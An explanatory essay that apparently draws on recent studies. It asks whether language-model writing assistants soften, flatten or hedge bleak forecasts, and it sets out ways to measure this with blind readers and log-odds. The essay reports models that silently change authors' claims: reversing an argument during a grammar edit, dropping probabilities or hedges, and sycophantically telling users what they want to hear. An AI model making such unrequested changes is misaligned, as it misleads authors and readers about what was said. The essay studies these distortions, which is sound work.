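# Do language models soften bleak forecasts in the writing they help produce?

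## What it would mean to soften a forecast

People now rely on large language models for a good part of their writing, including warnings of disasters such as pandemics, nuclear war or AI systems that escape human control. A reader of such a warning needs to know how likely the author thinks the disaster is, how bad it would be, when it might come and what could change the outcome. A claim about the future with those four parts is a forecast, whether or not the author puts numbers on them.

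Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, and 72% leaned toward agreeing that online writing feels "increasingly sanitized and artificially cheerful" as AI text spreads. If language models make forecasts more cheerful in the same way, readers will be less worried than the writers intended.

Suppose an analyst drafts this sentence and asks a model to improve it:

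> There is a 40% chance that a pandemic kills more than 100 million people before 2050, unless governments begin to inspect the laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

Here are three versions that might come back.

- *Softened:* There is about a 15% chance that a pandemic kills more than 100 million people before 2050, and governments can bring it lower still by inspecting the laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.
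- *Flattened:* Estimates of the chance that a pandemic kills more than 100 million people before 2050 vary widely. About 15% is a reasonable middle figure, and laboratory inspections might reduce it.
- *Hedged:* There may be something like a 40% chance that a pandemic kills a very large number of people by around the middle of the century, unless governments begin to inspect the laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, though any such estimate is uncertain.

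Softening is an edit that makes the future look better than the author said. It differs from flattening, which pulls both bleak and rosy text toward the middle, and from hedging, which makes a claim less definite without changing its direction. Most forecasts contain no numbers. They use phrases such as "probably" or "unless we act soon", which an edit can weaken without anyone noticing.

The softened and flattened versions above both contain the figure 15%, so nobody could tell from it whether the model softens or flattens, and testing the model on a thousand more bleak forecasts wouldn't help. To distinguish the two, a test must also have the model edit rosy forecasts, such as one from a second analyst who puts the chance at 1%. A model that softens will leave the 1% alone or lower it, while a model that flattens will raise it, perhaps to 5%. Researchers also need to report the bleak and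 rosy results separately, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If a model turns 40% into 25% and 1% into 16%, the average of the two forecasts stays the same, although each has changed by fifteen points.

The distinction matters to readers because some distortions are easier to undo than others. A reader who knew that a model halved every probability could double them again, but no reader could recover the difference between 40% and 20% if the model turned both into 15%. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured this kind of loss by having models polish everyday messages, then using software to judge how hostile each writer was. When Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B did the polishing, the software became much worse at ranking writers by hostility, and retraining it on polished text recovered only 39% of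 the loss. Hostility is very different from pandemic risk, but polishing could compress a set of forecasts in the same way, so that ten analysts who disagree sharply might all appear to hold roughly the same view.

### What a writing assistant does

A language model calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing. This training produces a program that continues text plausibly but does not answer requests well, so developers train it further.

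Much of the further training is preference training. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers often train a second model to imitate those judgments, because it can score far more answers than people could read. They then adjust the original model until it tends to produce answers that score well. If raters slightly prefer an encouraging answer to an equally accurate gloomy one, the model can learn to be encouraging, even though no step in the training explicitly calls for optimism.

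A writing assistant is a language model used to work on someone's text, whether in a chatbot or an email program. It can do several different jobs, some of which leave more room than others for changing a forecast.

Correcting means fixing spelling, grammar and punctuation, and it leaves the least room for changes. When Chen and Chen asked models to do only this, the models changed 3 to 6% of the text. Polishing means rewriting for style while keeping the meaning. When asked to polish a message, Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% of the text, while Alibaba's Qwen3-14B changed only 10%.

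When a model drafts text from an author's notes, it chooses many of the small words ("could", "likely", "eventually") that express a forecast's probability and timing. When it summarises, it has to leave things out, and the condition attached to a forecast is easy to drop. An assistant that suggests the next few words as someone types can influence a sentence before the author has decided how it ends.

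People ask for changes to existing text at least as often as they ask for new text. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a large sample of conversations by topic and found that writing was the most common work-related use. Requests to edit or critique text the user supplied were about 11% of all messages. Together with translation, they made up more than half of all writing requests.

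Some of this writing happens on the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site where people regularly argue about catastrophic risk. The forum now runs every new post through a detector and labels those that look partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The forum's policy recommends asking a model for feedback or grammar fixes. It also accepts having a model redraft a whole post, and describes with approval an author who goes back and forth with a model, from a spoken "mind-dump" to bullet points to an essay and back again.

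Authors can also underrate how much help they had. In August 2026 the news outlet Semafor ran a month of guest columns from three leading American newspapers through an AI detector. It scored one column, by a university provost, as 100% AI-written. He told Semafor that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check his grammar, according to beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). The detector may have been wrong, but a writer can also ask for a light polish, get back a text in which nearly every sentence is new, and still think of it as a light polish.

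### How much text passes through these tools

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and writing is among its top three uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). How much published text it helps produce is harder to measure, because few authors say when they have used it. Researchers rely on detectors, which are programs that look for wording patterns more common in AI text than in human text.

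The best current estimate is that by August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a model had written or edited (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*). The share was 33% among English-language pages and about 6% on American government sites. The researchers sampled about 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors made by the AI-text detectors.

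In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share in the same archive, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. The Pew team reported the raw share of pages that its detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for AI text that detection missed and left out pages with very little text. The Pew figure also covers many pages older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, though Pew notes that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date.

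Forecasts are more likely to appear in official statements and newspaper columns than in the shop listings and hairdressers' sites that are common on the web. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that models had written or substantially modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases and about 18% in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. Their data end in September 2024, when growth seemed to be levelling off, but Visokay and colleagues found that AI text spread nearly twice as fast on the web after January 2025 as in the two years before.

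*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector flagged about 9% of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or wholly AI-generated. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Across three years of opinion pieces from those papers, articles that mixed human and AI passages outnumbered fully generated ones by almost eight to one, which is consistent with authors getting help with their own arguments. A later check by Semafor flagged 50 of 310 guest columns, 40 of them only in part. One of the flagged pieces was about cyberattacks on water systems, a subject on which an author's degree of alarm matters.

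None of these figures measures whether or how the models changed the claims. A detector gives much the same result whether a model has reworded a forecast without changing its meaning or halved its probability.

### Why a model might push a forecast one way or another

If raters reward encouragement during preference training, models should add it to the text they edit. Dolezal and colleagues found a pattern that fits. They used a detector to identify AI-generated or AI-assisted sites among websites newly published from 2022 to 2025, then compared their sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is) with that of the other sites. The AI sites scored 0.70 on average and the others 0.34. Dolezal and colleagues attribute this to the "sycophantic and overoptimistic nature" of current models, where sycophancy means the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

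They didn't test that explanation, and there is a more ordinary one. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of .com pages contain AI text, five times the share on government sites. A page that sells holidays is cheerful no matter who wrote it. If sales pages are also the most likely to use AI, the AI pages will score higher on sentiment even if no model made a sentence more positive. Sentiment is also different from a forecast.

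Language models might also flatten views, moving unusual ones toward common ones, because they learn from a vast range of writing and favour likely continuations. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* describes University of Southern California research that found the variety of writing styles fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of stylistic variety on the web, but found that AI pages were more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were.

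A model that pulls forecasts toward a middle, though, may be pulling them toward the answer it produces most often, which could be rosy or grim, rather than toward a neutral average of human opinion. Bestvater and colleagues point out that models overuse some features of their training text. Em dashes, for instance, have become about twice as frequent on the web since 2023.

Sycophancy could also have a very different effect from the one Dolezal and colleagues expect. An author who believes catastrophe is near presumably wants to hear that the argument is strong, so a sycophantic model would keep the forecast bleak or make it bleaker. The same model would help an optimist sound more optimistic.

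Finally, some models may lean toward caution, since developers have reasons to train them to mention risks and avoid overconfident claims. A cautious model might add a missing danger to a rosy forecast and attach caveats to everything. Chen and Chen found a small hint that edits don't always make writing calmer. They used software to rate the distress of people reacting to news stories, and the ratings rose after Llama-3.1-8B polished the reactions, most of all for calm writers. But these ratings concern how the writers seemed to feel, and a distressed writer may not be predicting anything.

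Each of these tendencies would leave its own mark on a pair of forecasts:

| If the model mainly… | a bleak forecast becomes | a rosy forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| favours hope | less bleak | as rosy, or rosier |
| pulls toward a middle | less bleak | less rosy |
| follows the author | as bleak, or bleaker | as rosy, or rosier |
| leans toward caution | as bleak or bleaker, with more caveats | less rosy, with more caveats |

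The tendencies can also mix, and the balance may well change with the model and the request.

The direct test would be to give a writing assistant bleak long-term forecasts and then ask readers of the resulting text what they think the forecasts are. No such experiment appears to have been published. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, in which researchers have had models edit student essays, rewrite posts about climate change, summarise documents or give their own estimates of the risk of human extinction. An edited essay can show that a model shifts an author's position, but the essay may contain no probability or date to shift. When a model gives its own extinction estimate, there is a probability but no author whose view the model could misreport.

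## How to tell a change of tone from a change in the forecast

A writing assistant can make a forecast sound calmer without changing what it predicts. It can also change the prediction and leave every angry word in place. The way to tell these apart is to split the forecast into parts and compare each part before and after the edit. Take this invented paragraph:

> There is a 30% chance that a pandemic will kill more than 100 million people before 2050 if governments keep leaving virus laboratories uninspected. I have studied this for ten years and am confident in that estimate. It is a horrifying prospect, and the ministers who shrug it off are fools. They should start inspections this year.

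The first sentence contains a probability, a severity, a date and a condition. The rest adds two things that readers also need, which are how confident the author is and what the author thinks people should do. Suppose an assistant sends back this version:

> There is a 30% chance that a pandemic kills more than 100 million people before 2050 if governments continue to leave virus laboratories uninspected. I have studied this for ten years and am confident in that estimate. The prospect is very worrying, and ministers have been wrong to dismiss it. They should start inspections this year.

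The insult has gone and "horrifying" has become "very worrying", but all six parts are intact. This looks like a tonal edit, one after which a reader would still infer the same forecast. Now suppose a different assistant sends back this:

> A pandemic could kill more than 100 million people before 2050 if governments keep failing to inspect virus laboratories. I have studied this for ten years and am confident in this forecast. It is a horrifying prospect, and the ministers who shrug it off are fools. They should start inspections this year. Coordinated action can prevent this.

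This hopeful edit is as rude as the original, but four of the six parts have changed:

| Part | Original | Hopeful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | "could" |
| Severity | more than 100 million deaths | the same |
| Date | before 2050 | the same |
| Condition | applies if laboratories stay uninspected | the same, plus a claim that coordinated action can prevent the disaster |
| Confidence | confident that the chance is about 30% | confident that it could happen |
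| Recommended action | inspections this year | inspections this year, plus unspecified "coordinated action" |

"Could" can describe a 1% risk or a 60% risk. The new last sentence is a second forecast. The author never said how much inspections would help, and may think they would cut the risk only from 30% to 20%, since viruses also jump to people from animals. A reader who expects governments to cooperate may now conclude that the author expects no disaster.

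Climate scientists have kept some of these parts separate for years. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how to express uncertainty in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is, from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can be very confident that the chance of heads is 50%. The note also advises authors to consider judging a cause and its effect separately, because an effect can be nearly certain to follow from a cause that is doubtful.

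An edit can change how confident an author seems while the probability stays almost the same. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, gave 481 British people climate forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Readers took "unlikely" to mean about 24% and "a small possibility" to mean about 19%. But 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". If a model swapped one phrase for the other, a test that asked readers only for a probability would miss most of the effect.

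Going through six parts is laborious, but asking only whether the edit kept the overall meaning works badly, at least when a language model answers. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) altered the strength or precision of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example by changing "some streams" to "all streams", and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. Kaliutau then had one of those models, Gemma 4 31B, reword everything around the altered sentence and asked all four again. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the altered words were the only change, and 60 of 77 after the rewording. In one case, its response identified the change from "often" to "always" but described it as minor and approved the text.

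A short checklist of things to compare, such as frequency, certainty and causal claims, helped the judges a great deal. With it, DeepSeek approved only 1 of 78 reworded passages, though Gemma still approved 19 of 80. Some of the rejections may have had other causes, since the rewording seemed to introduce further changes of meaning in 20 of the 24 passages that Kaliutau reviewed. Kaliutau also did not test whether the checklist makes judges reject faithful paraphrases. Still, the judges missed the most when the whole text was reworded, which is what a polish usually does.

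### Asking readers what the author thinks

A comparison of parts shows what changed in the text, but it can't show how far "could" is from 30% in a reader's mind. For that, researchers have to ask readers. A good test would go like this:

1. The author privately writes down the probability they mean.
2. One group of people reads the original and another group reads the edited version. Nobody knows which version they have, or that a model edited one of them.
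3. Each reader answers the question "What probability do you think the author gives to this event?"
4. The researchers compare the two groups' answers with each other and with the author's number.

Readers estimate the author's view rather than give their own, which would also depend on what they already believed about pandemics. Separate groups read the original and the edited version because someone who had seen "30%" in the original would remember it when they read "could" in the edit. The author's private number matters when the original is vague. If the author means 30% but readers of the original infer 50%, an edit from which readers infer 30% has made the forecast clearer, even though it looks like softening.

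Suppose the typical answer falls from 30% to 15%. The natural way to measure the change is in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.847 at 30% and ln(0.15 / 0.85) = −1.735 at 15%. The shift is the second minus the first, about −0.89, and the minus sign means the event now seems less likely.

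Percentage points would be simpler than log-odds, but they obscure large changes in small risks. A fall from 51% to 50% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both one point, but the second halves the risk. In log-odds the shifts are −0.04 and −0.70. This matters for forecasts of catastrophe, which often involve small probabilities. Log-odds also give a shift of the same size whether the forecast is for a disaster or for avoiding it. If the chance of disaster falls from 30% to 15%, a shift of −0.89, the chance of avoiding it rises from 70% to 85%, a shift of +0.89. Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers have to cap them, say at 0.1% and 99.9%.

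Readers can answer similar questions about the other parts, such as how many deaths the author expects and by when. For the hopeful edit, it would help to ask them for two probabilities, one if governments inspect the laboratories and one if they don't, because the added sentence mostly affects the first.

The test would need many readers because people disagree about how certain a text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, showed 129 people pairs of unlabelled texts, an original and a rewrite, and asked which was more certain. The participants' agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Belem and colleagues then used a language model as the judge for their main experiments, after finding that its answers matched the human consensus better than a typical individual's did. A model judge could cheaply screen thousands of edited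 forecasts, but theirs only compares the certainty of two texts. Nobody has shown that such a judge can estimate the probability readers would infer.

### A mirrored forecast and a human editor

Even a clear shift of −0.89 would not show that the assistant favours hope. It might make every event sound less likely, good or bad. To find out, researchers can give it a mirrored forecast, with the same structure and the same number but a happy outcome:

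> There is a 30% chance that a single vaccine will protect people against every strain of flu before 2050 if governments keep funding the research.

An assistant that softens bleak forecasts will leave this forecast unchanged or raise its probability. If the assistant instead cuts both forecasts to 15%, it may be flattening them or lowering every probability it edits. Having it edit a 1% pandemic forecast as well would show which.

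The bleak and rosy forecasts need separate before-and-after comparisons, because readers interpret the same words differently in each. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people took a phrase to mean a higher probability when the consequences were more severe. If "likely" means something different for a plague and for a vaccine, comparing readers' answers across the two would confuse the effect of the topic with the effect of the edit. The finding also suggests that an assistant could lower the probability readers infer by making the death toll sound smaller, without changing the word "likely".

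The other control is a human copy-editor who gets the same forecasts and instructions as the model, because people also change meanings when they edit. If the model's version moves readers by −0.89 and the copy-editor's moves them by −0.30, the model's effect beyond ordinary editing is −0.59.

Belem and colleagues offer a rough idea of how such a comparison might turn out. They had five models rewrite scientific findings as if for the *New York Times*, and their judge detected a change in certainty in 44 to 75% of the rewrites. The same judge detected a change in 24% of news texts that people had written about the same findings. They note that the comparison was not controlled, since the human writers had other goals and more context.

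A third comparison is a mechanical paraphrase. Chen and Chen translated messages into German and back, which changed 21% of the words without trying to improve the writing. Software could still rank the writers by hostility 92% as well as before. After Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages, changing 36% of the words, the software could rank the writers 42% as well as it could from the originals. The extra rewriting probably explains only part of that gap. The rest presumably comes from what the model treats as good writing.

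All this takes more work than running sentiment software on the two texts, but that software measures emotional wording, not the forecast. Changing "30%" to "15%" in the original paragraph leaves every emotional word in place, so the score should hardly move. The tonal edit would probably raise the score, although the forecast is the same. Chen and Chen's results show that a stable sentiment score guarantees little. After Llama's polishing, software could sort messages into positive, neutral and negative as well as before, even though more than half of the information about hostility was gone.

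### When the probability is a word

The IPCC has tried to standardize what words such as "likely" mean. The ranges in the table below come from Mastrandrea and colleagues. The other columns come from Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025). Their paper, *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, compares four chatbots' answers with an earlier review of how people read such phrases.

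| Phrase | IPCC range | People's average | Chatbots' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | | |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 84% | 82% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 72% | 69% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | | |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 18% | 19% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | | |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | | |

The IPCC's ranges for "likely" and "very likely" overlap, so an author who puts an outcome at 95% can correctly use either term. A model that deletes "very" therefore leaves a sentence that is still true by the IPCC's definitions. But if the deletion moves readers' estimates from 84% to 72%, as the averages suggest, that is a drop of 0.71 in log-odds, not far short of the drop from 30% to 15%. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range where the evidence allows one.

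Extra hedges can also change the probability a forecast conveys, even if the editor only meant to sound careful. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people who meet several probability words in one statement tend to average them. If so, an assistant that added "possibly" throughout the forecasts it edited would make very likely disasters seem less likely and very unlikely ones seem more likely.

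Models interpret these words roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven phrases, and the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people. Their probabilities tended to be somewhat higher, most of all for "possible", which averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people. A model that replaced an author's words with figures might therefore make a risk look slightly larger than readers would have inferred from the words.

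An assistant that drafts text from an author's figures has to turn numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this. They simulated 100 predictions, combining ten probabilities from 5% to 95% with ten degrees of uncertainty about the probability. For each prediction, a model saw 100 sample values and had to pick one of the IPCC's seven phrases for likelihood and one of seven phrases for uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". They presented the predictions as being about floods, cancer, dangerous drug reactions, gambling, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights. They repeated every test ten times at each of ten settings for the randomness of the model's output.

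They scored consistency by how often a model chose the same phrase for the same input. They scored calibration by taking pairs of predictions that the model had described differently and checking whether the higher one had the stronger phrase. They then reduced the score of any model that used only some of the phrases:

calibration = (share of pairs in the right order) × log(number of phrases used) / log(7)

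A model that ordered everything correctly with only three phrases would score 0.56.

| Model | Calibration, likelihood | Calibration, uncertainty | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
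| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Most models gave fairly consistent answers, but only GPT-5.4, the most capable of the nine, matched likelihood phrases to probabilities very well. Six of the others are small, with eight billion parameters or fewer. All nine were bad at describing uncertainty, mostly using middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the data showed. Giving them exact summary figures instead of raw samples didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by variance, so the low scores partly reflect the choice of measure. But if an assistant also uses middling phrases for an author's confidence, a forecaster who is sure of a figure will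 sound much like one who is guessing.

The calibration score doesn't show whether the errors leaned toward reassurance, because it only measures whether the phrases are in the right order. A model that called a 30% risk "very unlikely" and a 60% risk "unlikely" would have them in the right order while understating both. In a separate check, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the probabilities with the midpoints of published ranges for each phrase. All nine models tended to overstate how likely things were, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 0.01 on average. That is evidence against a general habit of playing down probabilities. But overstating the chance of a good event, such as seeing the northern lights, makes a forecast more cheerful, and the researchers give a single average for each model rather than separate figures for good and bad events. They found no consistent effect of high stakes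 on calibration, but that result also concerns only the order of the phrases. The study therefore doesn't show whether models describe bad events more gently than good ones.

At the bottom of the scale, there is one hint that GPT-5.4's wording was too reassuring. The lowest simulated probability was 5%, and GPT-5.4 used all seven phrases at least once, so it must have described a chance of about 5% or more as "exceptionally unlikely", a phrase the IPCC reserves for 1% or less. By the same reasoning, it must have called a chance of around 95% "virtually certain". The scoring rewarded using all seven phrases, since a model that followed the IPCC's ranges exactly would have needed only five and scored 0.83. Having a fixed list may also have encouraged GPT-5.4 to use all of it. Even so, the difference between 5% and 1% matters a great deal to an author who writes about human extinction.

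### Numbers and hedges that go missing

An assistant can also leave the number out, as the hopeful edit did. In March 2025, Jackson and colleagues sent ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulated patient questions about what words such as "rare" or "common" meant for a medical risk. The odds that a chatbot gave no number were 3.25 times as high when the condition was severe, and 4.63 times as high when the patient sounded anxious. Claude gave no number in 31% of its answers overall and in 43% of its answers to anxious patients. ChatGPT and Gemini rarely gave any patient a number.

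These chatbots withheld numbers, which is different from reassuring someone, and they were answering questions rather than editing. They are also old now. But if writing assistants withhold numbers in the same way, the bleakest forecasts would be the most likely to lose theirs, and readers would have to guess what the author meant by the remaining words.

When models rewrite medical text, they tend to remove the hedges. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" or "no evidence of" a condition. The models summarised each document for a doctor or rewrote it in plain language for a patient. They often left out the condition. Where they kept it, they preserved the original certainty in 34 to 46% of cases. In 38 to 45%, they removed the qualifying phrase and stated the condition as a fact,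 so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". They made the text more hedged in about 2%.

Explicitly telling the models to preserve uncertainty raised the share they kept to between 43 and 63%, with larger gains in summaries. The models seemed able to recognise different levels of certainty. When Du and colleagues asked directly, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the right level 78% of the time. BERTScore, a common automatic measure of similarity in meaning, did not detect the problem, staying at about 82% in every condition however much uncertainty the models had removed. The benchmark is imperfect, because simple rules picked out the phrases and reviewers judged only 82% of a sample correct.

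For a patient, "pneumonia" is worse news than "possible pneumonia", so the models were making these documents bleaker. Dropping hedges could also make a forecast bleaker or rosier, since changing "may" to "will" strengthens both "a pandemic may kill 100 million people" and "inspections may prevent it". An assistant could make both changes in one paragraph, which is another reason to check the condition separately from the probability.

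Belem and colleagues found a similar tendency in rewrites of single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the five models they tested raised a sentence's certainty at least 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 more often lowered the certainty of radiology sentences. Repeated editing can strengthen this tendency. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five.

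They also told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. With all three instructions, the models still changed the certainty of 40% of the sentences when they paraphrased scientific findings, down from 51%. The models raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, so an average would have hidden these changes. An author whose "may" has become "will" isn't helped by the opposite change in someone else's text, so a blind-reader test needs to report how far individual forecasts move as well as the average.

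## Student essays edited by language models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of what happens to an argument when a language model helps write it. In the first, models edited students' essays about self-driving cars. In the second, volunteers wrote essays about money and happiness, some with a chatbot. The third compared human-written and AI-written reviews of scientific papers.

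None of the three had readers estimate what probability an author had in mind. But the essays about cars contain many forecasts, such as that the cars will end road accidents or damage the economy, so the edited versions give some idea of what a model does to a forecast.

### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

The essays come from a public 2021 collection that predates ChatGPT. Each student wrote a draft, received comments from an expert and then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the 86 first drafts to OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, sometimes with the expert's comments and sometimes without. The students' revisions serve as the human control.

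The models received five kinds of request:

- *General:* revise the essay.
- *Minimal:* rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count.
- *Grammar:* revise the essay for grammar.
- *Completion:* treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay.
- *Expansion:* add detail and depth to the ideas in the draft.

The label "minimal" is misleading, since that prompt tells the model to rewrite the whole essay. Only the grammar request resembles proofreading.

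To compare the edits, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, and mostly in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as a shift toward support for self-driving cars, but they give examples rather than a count of how many essays changed sides. Some of the movement may reflect style, because the models' general revisions also cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and used 57 to 90% more adjectives.

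How much the essays changed depended heavily on the request. In one embedding, grammar edits by gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-flash shifted the essays by about 0.04 to 0.05, while the "minimal" rewrites shifted them by 0.24 to 0.35. An author who asks only for grammar fixes therefore seems to run a much smaller risk than one who asks for a rewrite.

The study's evidence on optimism comes mostly from counting emotional words. Software checked each essay against a standard list of words people associate with positive or negative feelings. In general revisions, the models raised the share of positive words by 37 to 54%, while the students' revisions typically changed the share of any type of emotional word by less than 5%. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models "systematically reframe arguments in more positive, optimistic terms".

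However, the share of negative words also rose, by 24 to 38%. The ratio of positive to negative words could therefore have risen by as much as 24%, if the largest positive rise went with the smallest negative one (1.54 / 1.24 = 1.24), or hardly changed, if the smallest positive rise went with the largest negative one (1.37 / 1.38 = 0.99). So the counts are compatible with anything from a moderate shift toward positive words to no shift.

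Part of the rise may not involve emotion, because when a model removes words like "I" and "the", every other kind of word becomes a larger share of the text. Counting words from a list also doesn't separate good news from bad, since "danger" would count the same way in "these cars add danger" and "these cars remove danger".

### What happened to the forecasts

Abdulhai and colleagues include an example of a grammar edit to a sceptical essay. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America was not ready for self-driving cars. The edit reversed the first claim, so that the perks do outweigh the cons, but kept the conclusion.

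This is a serious error, and it is hard to spot because the conclusion is unchanged. The original gives the impression that the student expected more harm than good, but a reader of the edited version would probably think the student was hopeful about the cars and only wanted to wait.

The example shows that a model asked to fix grammar can still change the argument. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose it as an illustration. Nor does it show that the errors tend to make essays more hopeful, since a model that sometimes reverses a comparison could just as easily make an enthusiast's essay gloomy. To find out, someone would have to compare the positions of all 86 essays, sceptical and enthusiastic, before and after each edit.

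The paper's appendix allows a small version of that comparison, because it prints gpt-5-mini's grammar edits of three whole essays. One student was wary of the cars and wouldn't buy one, and the edit kept both points. The other two essays made clear predictions:

| Essay | Student's draft | After the grammar edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" | In the near term, they are "likely" to hinder society more than they help it |
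| Enthusiastic | Traffic incidents "could eventually cease" | The cars "could substantially reduce the number and severity of crashes" |

In the sceptical essay, the edit changed "will" to "likely" and limited an open-ended prediction to the near term, which leaves room for the cars to turn out well later. In the enthusiastic essay, a predicted end to accidents became a reduction. These changes have nothing to do with grammar. Both forecasts became less extreme, which is consistent with flattening, but two essays are far too few to establish a pattern.

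The edit of the sceptical essay softened the forecast but made the student's nearby warning about hackers more alarming, adding that an attack could have worse results than a typical human mistake.

The appendix also has all three models expand the same essays. One student argued that if everyone used self-driving cars, the loss of jobs would damage the economy. Another predicted that the cars would eliminate speeding, drunk driving and several other causes of accidents. The models treated these two forecasts quite differently:

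| Model | Bleak forecast about the economy | Rosy forecast about accidents |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | Weaker: workers "could" face significant unemployment without retraining and support | Weaker: the cars "can reduce" such accidents |
| gemini-2.5-flash | Less certain: the cars "could" do substantial harm to the economy without retraining and support | At least as strong: dangerous driving will be "systematically eradicated" |
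| Claude Haiku | Stronger: "catastrophic" job losses and perhaps a recession | About as strong: such driving would "become impossible" |

On these two essays, gpt-5-mini moved both forecasts toward the middle, gemini-2.5-flash leaned towards hope and Claude Haiku kept to the author's outlook. These results don't establish settled traits of the models, because a request to expand an essay invites new material and another run might give different results.

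The two weaker versions of the economic forecast, by gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, also added a condition. The student had said that the damage would happen if everyone adopted the cars. In these versions, it may happen if governments or employers also fail to help the workers. Claude Haiku's version mentioned retraining too, but still described the damage as severe.

The students' second drafts offer some evidence of what they originally meant. The wary student's first draft weighed both sides before rejecting the cars for personal use. After the expert's comments, the student took a firmer position, writing that society should not popularise the cars because they would make people less attentive, eliminate jobs and cope badly with the weather. gpt-5-mini's general revision of the same first draft supported "continued development and careful integration" of the technology. The comments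 may have strengthened the student's opposition, but the model's revision moved the essay towards support.

All three models are small, fast versions of their developers' products from 2025 or earlier. (The paper labels the Claude model as version 3.5 in its charts but as version 4.5 in its sample essays.) Newer and larger models may be better at editing an essay without changing its argument.

### The same essays, with a more neutral tone

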